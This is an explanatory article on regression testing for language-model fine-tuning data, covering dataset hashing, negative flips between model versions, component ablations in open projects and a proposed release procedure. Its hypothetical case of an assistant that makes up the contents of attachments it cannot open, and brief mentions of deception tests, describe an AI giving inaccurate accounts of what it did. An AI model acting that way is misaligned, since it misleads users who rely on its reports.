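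A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file's contents. Changing a single character changes the hash, so two people whose files have the same hash can be practically certain that they have the same data. Each version can then be recorded in a manifest, a small text file that lists every component dataset with its hash and weight. Version-control tools keep the old manifests and show what changed between any two of them. *Alteron* (2026), a tool for comparing versions of text classifiers, also stores the test set with a hash and manifest, so that every version is tested on the same questions.

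A hash of the data isn't enough to reproduce a training run. The result can also depend on the chat template, the fixed text that the training code puts around each message to mark who is speaking. *Tulu 3* (2024), Ai2's account of how it built that model, reports average scores from 51.6 to 53.0 for five templates applied to the same data. The record must also include the training code, starting weights, order of the examples and random seed, as well as anything done after training. Ettinger and colleagues made the supervised version of their reasoning model by averaging the weights of two runs with different learning rates, so no single run would reproduce it.

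Tracing where the examples came from takes more manual work. Many public datasets are compiled from others, and the Tülu team had to trace the parts of these datasets by hand to check their licences. They excluded ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users had shared without agreeing to their use in training, and then had to remove the part of another dataset that contained it. If every example had a record of its source, a developer could find all the copies of a bad one with a single search.

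### Why the changed lines don't show the changed behaviour

When a programmer edits a function, software can list the other parts of the program that call it, so the programmer knows where to look first for problems. Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) point out in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* that such tools are far less common for data. With full fine-tuning, a list of what one example can affect would be useless because it would include nearly every answer.

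Sculley and colleagues call this the "Changing Anything Changes Everything" principle. They were writing about prediction systems that combine many input signals, where altering one signal can change how much the model relies on all the others. They also applied the principle to learning settings and data selection. It is too strong if taken literally, since many data changes have effects too small to notice. But a developer can't rule out an effect on any particular behaviour just by reading the edit.

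Correcting an error can make a model worse. Sculley and colleagues describe a model that has learned to compensate for a badly calibrated input signal, so its predictions get worse when the signal is corrected. Something similar could happen in fine-tuning. Suppose one component of the dataset makes a model ramble, and a developer adds a second component of very short answers to counteract it. If someone later fixes the rambling answers, the model may become too terse. The fix would improve every line it changed, but the short answers now causing the problem would not be among those lines.

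### What makes versions hard to test

#### Too many things change between versions

Developers rarely change one component at a time. In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) report that the teams building OLMo 1 to 3 repeatedly added, removed, revised and split datasets. Their work concerns pretraining, where each change can alter the best proportions for all the datasets. To find new proportions, they trained many small models on different mixtures and fitted a regression to the results. They could usually keep the relative proportions of the unchanged datasets and recompute only the rest. Over five updates, this gave 95% of the benefit of recomputing everything, with 74% fewer small training runs.

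The shortcut works best when the changed and unchanged datasets affect different tasks, which suggests that some edits can be treated separately. However, the researchers measured only average performance on 52 tasks in mathematics, code and question answering, and an average can hide a change in a single behaviour.

The base model often changes as well. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned successive base models on the same narrow task data with the same procedure. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending for a passage, moving from Llama 1 to Llama 2 hardly changed accuracy (72.74% to 72.91%), but 10.27% of answers went from right to wrong. Some would probably have flipped anyway, since Xie and colleagues found a rate of about 4% in a much smaller model when they changed only the random seed. Still, a developer can't assume that a dataset tested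 on one base model will have the same effects on the next.

#### Faults pass from one version to the next

Examples written by a model can pass on its habits. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, two Chinese models, wrote much of the reasoning in the Olmo 3 Think demonstrations. Ettinger and colleagues filtered out reasoning that contained too many Chinese characters or reflected Chinese political values. For the Instruct model, they replaced answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1. This kind of change keeps the prompts the same but may introduce different habits.

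Filters work only for habits that someone has noticed, and mentions of goblins had already entered OpenAI's training demonstrations by the time anyone searched for them. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI has since built new tools to audit its models' behaviour and remove such faults from data and rewards.

A company may also start training the next model before it has diagnosed a fault in the last one, as happened with GPT-5.5. If both models have the fault, a regression test that compares them won't detect it. Such a test can also miss slow deterioration. If each release is allowed to lose one point, ten releases can lose ten points without failing the test. Comparing every version with a fixed older model, as well as with its predecessor, would reveal the accumulated loss.

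#### The tests change too

Ettinger and colleagues mark 10 of the 19 tasks in their chat evaluations as new since OLMo 2. Some of the older tasks have little room left for improvement. Their 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, for example, scored 94.4, 92.4 and 95.1 on the MATH benchmark after its three stages of training. To compare their new models with OLMo 2, they ran OLMo 2 on the newer tasks where possible. Developers can do this only while they still have the old weights, and customers of a commercial model can't do it once the company withdraws the model.

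A score can also fall because the data improved. The Tülu team removed training examples that overlapped with test questions, including 11.3% of one mathematics dataset. Average performance dropped slightly, probably in part because the model had memorised fewer of the answers. A rule against any drop in score would have rejected the cleaner data.

#### There may be no single correct answer

Two good answers to a request for advice can share almost no words, so a regression test can't work by comparing text. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes rerunning a frozen set of important cases and past failures after every change. The test checks constraints, such as no weakened refusals and no new factual errors.

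*Alteron* checks whether a classifier still behaves as it should when someone alters its input. Across three model updates, 16 of 81 comparisons crossed preset thresholds, and 11 of those were serious enough to block a release. A chat model is harder to test this way because it has no fixed set of labels.

Checking constraints such as programming language and output format can catch faults that a correctness score misses. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual check of several Claude versions. One wrote JavaScript when asked for Python, and another wrapped its output in metadata that would break a program expecting plain results. One model's code passed every test one day and failed one the next day. The researchers suspect an unannounced change by the provider, but random variation could explain a single failure.

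### What regression studies found

Most of these studies compare released models, which differ in much more than their fine-tuning data, so they show how common regressions are after updates in general but don't measure how many a data edit causes.

*(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2024) tested how well five OpenAI models from 2022 and 2023 labelled comments as toxic or not, using four prompts on each of two datasets. The study treated each of the ten pairs of models as a possible update, which gave 80 comparisons, and accuracy fell in 47 of them. Only four of the pairs were consecutive releases. For those, according to the figures in the paper's results table, accuracy fell in 16 of 32 comparisons.

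The effect of one update to GPT-3.5 Turbo depended on the prompt. The update lowered accuracy on general comments by 9.6 points with a simple instruction, but raised it by 4.1 points when the prompt also included two examples. Overall, 10.9% of answers went from right to wrong. In 63.8% of these cases, the model had given the same answer in all 20 tries, so not all of them were borderline.

Ma and colleagues also found that 90% of the regressions on GitHub discussions involved toxic discussions, which made up only 42.5% of that dataset. They therefore recommend testing groups of similar cases, called slices. Individual answers flip too often for each flip to count as a failure, and an average over the whole dataset can hide a loss concentrated in one group.

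#### The same Kotlin data in two models

*ReCatcher* (Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of data. The tool has two models write Python programs for the same tasks, ten times each, then compares correctness, style and speed. It was applied to public versions of CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder that had been fine-tuned only on exercises in Kotlin, another programming language. The table gives the change in percentage points after fine-tuning.

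| Model and test | Correct programs | Syntax errors |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama, HumanEval+ | +1.95 | +12.93 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, HumanEval+ | +14.94 | +1.04 |
| CodeLlama, BigCodeBench | +3.41 | +0.69 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, BigCodeBench | +9.32 | +3.44 |

Correctness improved in every case, so a test of correctness alone would have missed the extra syntax errors. Abbassi and colleagues conclude that the same dataset has a consistent effect on different models. In the table, the effects go in the same direction but differ in size. On HumanEval+, CodeLlama's syntax errors rose twelve times as much as DeepSeek-Coder's, but on BigCodeBench they rose less than DeepSeek-Coder's. There is only one fine-tuned version of each model, so some of the difference may be seed variation.

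The choice of test mattered for commercial models too. Moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o raised the share of correct programs by 4.15 points on HumanEval+ but lowered it by 12.19 points on BigCodeBench.

#### Can a developer tell which answers will break?

In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) looked for warning signs that an answer had gone from right to wrong. They tested five updates within open model families, using models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The simplest candidate was the new model's confidence. They also measured how far the old and new versions disagreed, for instance in the probability each gave to the same answer.

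Confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions and easier mathematics, while disagreement helped more often with code and harder mathematics. Combining several measures of disagreement rarely beat the best one. The evidence for code is weak because each update had only 10 to 17 negative flips on HumanEval. Sheng and Lu suggest sending risky questions back to the old model, which would mean keeping both versions in service.

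Their negative flip rate is not comparable with most others because they divide by the number of questions the old model got right. If the old model got 800 of 1,000 questions right and the new one got 50 of those wrong, their rate is 6.25%, compared with 5% when dividing by all questions.

#### Updating the judge

LLM judges also change between versions. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examines models that grade how relevant a document is to a search query. With the UMBRELA grading prompt, moving from Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash gave a regression rate of only 2.3%, but the EXAM prompt gave much higher rates for nearly all model families. A developer who changes the judge during a comparison may measure a shift in the judge rather than in the tested model. Rescoring the stored answers from both versions of the tested model with the same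 judge avoids this.

### Training the new model to keep old answers

A developer can also try during training to prevent negative flips, where the new model loses an answer that the old one had right. Echterhoff and colleagues start with a new model already fine-tuned for a task, then train it further on the same data. When the model's most likely next token is correct, they pull its probabilities towards those it gave before this extra training. When that token is wrong, they pull them towards the old model's, whether or not the old model was right.

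Let $p_{\text{old}}$, $p_{\text{new}}$ and $p_C$ be the probabilities given by the old model, the new model and the compatible model in training. With $m_i=1$ when the compatible model's choice of token $i$ is wrong and 0 otherwise, the loss over $n$ tokens is

$$L=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[m_i\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{old},i}\,\|\,p_{C,i})+(1-m_i)\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{new},i}\,\|\,p_{C,i})\right].$$

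KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. For the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, this rule reduced negative flips by 34% on a test of physical common sense. Pulling the new model towards the old one only where the old one had been right reduced them by 20%. Echterhoff and colleagues see another advantage in their rule. When the new model can't do better, it tends to repeat the old one's mistakes, which users may already know how to work around.

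The benefits varied widely between updates. All figures in the table are percentages, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Update and test | Accuracy, ordinary update | Accuracy, compatible update | Negative flips, ordinary | Negative flips, compatible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to 2, HellaSwag | 72.91 | 79.53 | 10.27 | 6.10 |
| Phi 1.5 to 2, HellaSwag | 78.02 | 77.86 | 3.09 | 3.33 |
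| Phi 1.5 to 2, GSM8K | 48.18 | 50.68 | 5.88 | 4.17 |
| Phi 1 to 1.5, GSM8K | 30.02 | 26.99 | 2.01 | 1.97 |

Part of the Llama improvement comes from higher accuracy, since a model that makes fewer mistakes has fewer chances to turn a right answer into a wrong one. But Llama's errors fell by only 24%, while its negative flips fell by 41%, so the method did more than raise accuracy. The method was least useful when the old model was poor. Phi 1 solved only 3.4% of the mathematics problems, and training its successor to stay closer to it lowered the successor's accuracy by 3 points and barely reduced flips.

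The method requires another round of training with access to the old model, though users need only the new one afterwards. Echterhoff and colleagues didn't test it on updates that change the vocabulary. They also warn that it may transfer the old model's biases, which they didn't measure. This is a serious drawback when the edit is meant to remove an unwanted behaviour, because the training may bring it back. A developer could perhaps apply the method only to prompts outside the target behaviour. That would be a new experiment, since the published ones fine-tune models for single tasks rather than on the large mixtures used for general assistants.

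### Component ablations in open projects

The Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 teams published experiments on the components of their data mixtures. The Tülu team retrained its 8-billion-parameter model on the supervised mixture with one part left out. WildChat is a collection of real user conversations, and the persona data consists of tasks written from the viewpoints of many invented people.

| Data removed | Main loss (points) | Largest change in a skill the data wasn't meant to teach (points) |
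|---|---|---|
| Safety | Safety, −18.4 | Reading comprehension, −1.9 |
| WildChat | Chat quality, −4.9 | Instruction following, −2.7 |
| Persona data | Instruction following, −19.2 | Truthfulness, +2.1 |
| Mathematics | School mathematics, −12.1 | Instruction following, −2.2 |

These are among the best published ablations of a large mixture, and they suggest that most effects on benchmarks stay close to the intended skill. But they include no test for something like sycophancy. Each row comes from one run, and the team doesn't report how much individual benchmark scores vary between seeds.

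The persona data included many mathematics problems. The school mathematics score was 0.6 points higher without it, although *Tulu 3* describes the change as a fall. Removing all the mathematics data lowered the score by 12.1 points. The other mathematics datasets were evidently enough to teach this skill, so the persona problems may be redundant rather than useless.

#### When safety data lowers coding scores

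The Tülu team describes safety data as "generally orthogonal" to the rest, meaning that it hardly affects other skills. The Olmo 3 results conflict with this. Ettinger and colleagues added as many as 100,000 safety examples to each of two base mixtures of 100,000 examples. The table compares their results with the Tülu ablation.

| Mixture | Coding, without and with safety data | Instruction following, without and with |
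|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, full mixture | 84.5, 86.2 | 71.0, 72.8 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, base mixture | 23.2, 14.0 | 61.7, 56.0 |
| Olmo 3 Think, base mixture | 35.4, 31.7 | 35.7, 40.9 |

The share of safety data probably explains much of the difference. Safety data could make up as much as half of the mixture in the Olmo experiments, but it makes up only about 5% of the final Instruct data. The starting models and the other examples also differ. Safety data moved instruction following in opposite directions in the two Olmo experiments. A component's effect therefore seems to depend on what it is combined with, though single runs can't show this conclusively. Neither team reports adding or removing components in pairs, which would measure interactions directly.

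Ettinger and colleagues kept at least part of every dataset they tested because each generally helped on at least one evaluation. This is a weak reason to keep data, because their Think experiments used nine benchmarks. If a useless dataset were equally likely to raise or lower each score, independently of the others, it would have a 99.8% chance of raising at least one.

#### Choosing the best run

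The Tülu team also trained on identical data with different seeds. Five models with 8 billion parameters had average scores between 59.8 and 60.1, but three with 70 billion parameters had average scores of 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6. The team used the best run at each size as its final supervised model.

This is sensible for users but biases the baseline for the next version. The mean of the three larger models is 71.5, so a single new run on the same data would, on average, look about 1.1 points worse than the chosen one. A developer can avoid this by comparing the new runs with all the old runs, or by picking the best of an equal number of runs for each version.

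### A release procedure for adding 300 examples

The following procedure combines the methods described so far. It is not an established standard, and its thresholds are invented. Suppose an assistant makes up the contents of attachments it can't open. The developer writes 300 examples in which the assistant says it can't open the attachment, and plans to add them to a mixture of a million examples and retrain from the same starting model.

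#### What to log

Before training, the developer records:

- the hashes of the old and new data, the number of tokens in each component, and the weights and order of the examples;
- the source of each new example, including the model and prompt that wrote it;
- the starting weights, training code, chat template and seeds;
- the target behaviour and its domain, so that nobody can redefine a side effect later;
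- the hash of the test set, the version of the judge and its rubric, and the settings for generating answers.

Sculley and colleagues recommend writing each new configuration as a small change from the last one and checking basic facts about it automatically. Here the check should confirm that the new version contains all the old examples and exactly 300 new ones. A check like this might have caught the mistake when Anthropic accidentally left a dataset out of early Claude Opus 4 candidates.

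#### Which runs to repeat

The developer starts with a small stress test, fine-tuning a few copies of the current model on the 300 examples mixed with a few thousand ordinary ones. It also trains control copies on the same prompts with ordinary answers. The test exaggerates the new examples' effects, but it is only meant to find behaviours worth measuring, such as refusing to read attachments that the model can open. A language model can suggest other behaviours to measure after reading the examples.

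The developer then does four full training runs on each version, enough that a difference can reach statistical significance despite seed variation. The four runs on the old version can also serve as the baseline for later edits if nothing else changes. A developer who can't afford this can use a smaller model from the same family, but a pass is then weaker evidence than a failure.

The developer then picks one of the new models by a rule fixed in advance and tests it more thoroughly, since it is the one people will use. These tests should include an automated audit, a comparison of its answers with the old model's, and runs with reasoning switched on and off.

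#### Which thresholds to set in advance

| Measure | Threshold | If the version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Admits that it can't open an attachment | At least 80% of 500 new prompts, up from 40% | Revise the examples |
| Average benchmark score | 95% interval for the change stays above −1 point | Don't release |
| Deception and other serious faults | No rise that a second test on fresh prompts confirms | Don't release |
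| Negative flips in each slice | At most 1 point above the rate between two old-version runs | Read the flipped answers |
| Average score against a fixed older model | No more than 2 points lower | Don't release |

The planned runs may be too few to test some limits. If scores vary between seeds as much as they did for the smaller Tülu model, four runs per version give a 95% interval of about ±0.2 points, which is narrow enough to test a one-point limit. With the larger model's variation, the interval is about ±2.3 points, and even an edit with no effect would usually fail. Narrowing it to ±1 point would take about 15 runs per version, though this estimate is very rough because it is based on three seeds. The developer should do this calculation before training, then either pay for more runs or accept a looser limit, and shouldn't change the limit after seeing the result.

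If a dataset version fails a test and the developer rewrites the training examples, the next version needs to be tested on some new prompts. Otherwise the developer may end up choosing examples that happen to suit the test.

#### Which risks remain

A harmful behaviour may rise from 1 answer in 10,000 to 1 in 2,000. A test with 2,300 answers would then contain about one bad answer, which no statistical test could distinguish from chance. Other side effects may appear only with a trigger that no tester tried, or in a behaviour that nobody thought to measure. The developer should therefore keep the old model ready for a rollback and, after release, read samples of real conversations from users who have agreed to this.

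The result also applies only to this mixture and base model. If another team later removes a component that was counteracting the 300 examples, the side effects of those examples may appear even though the examples haven't changed. The developer should store the stress-test results with the examples, because whoever makes that later edit will need them.
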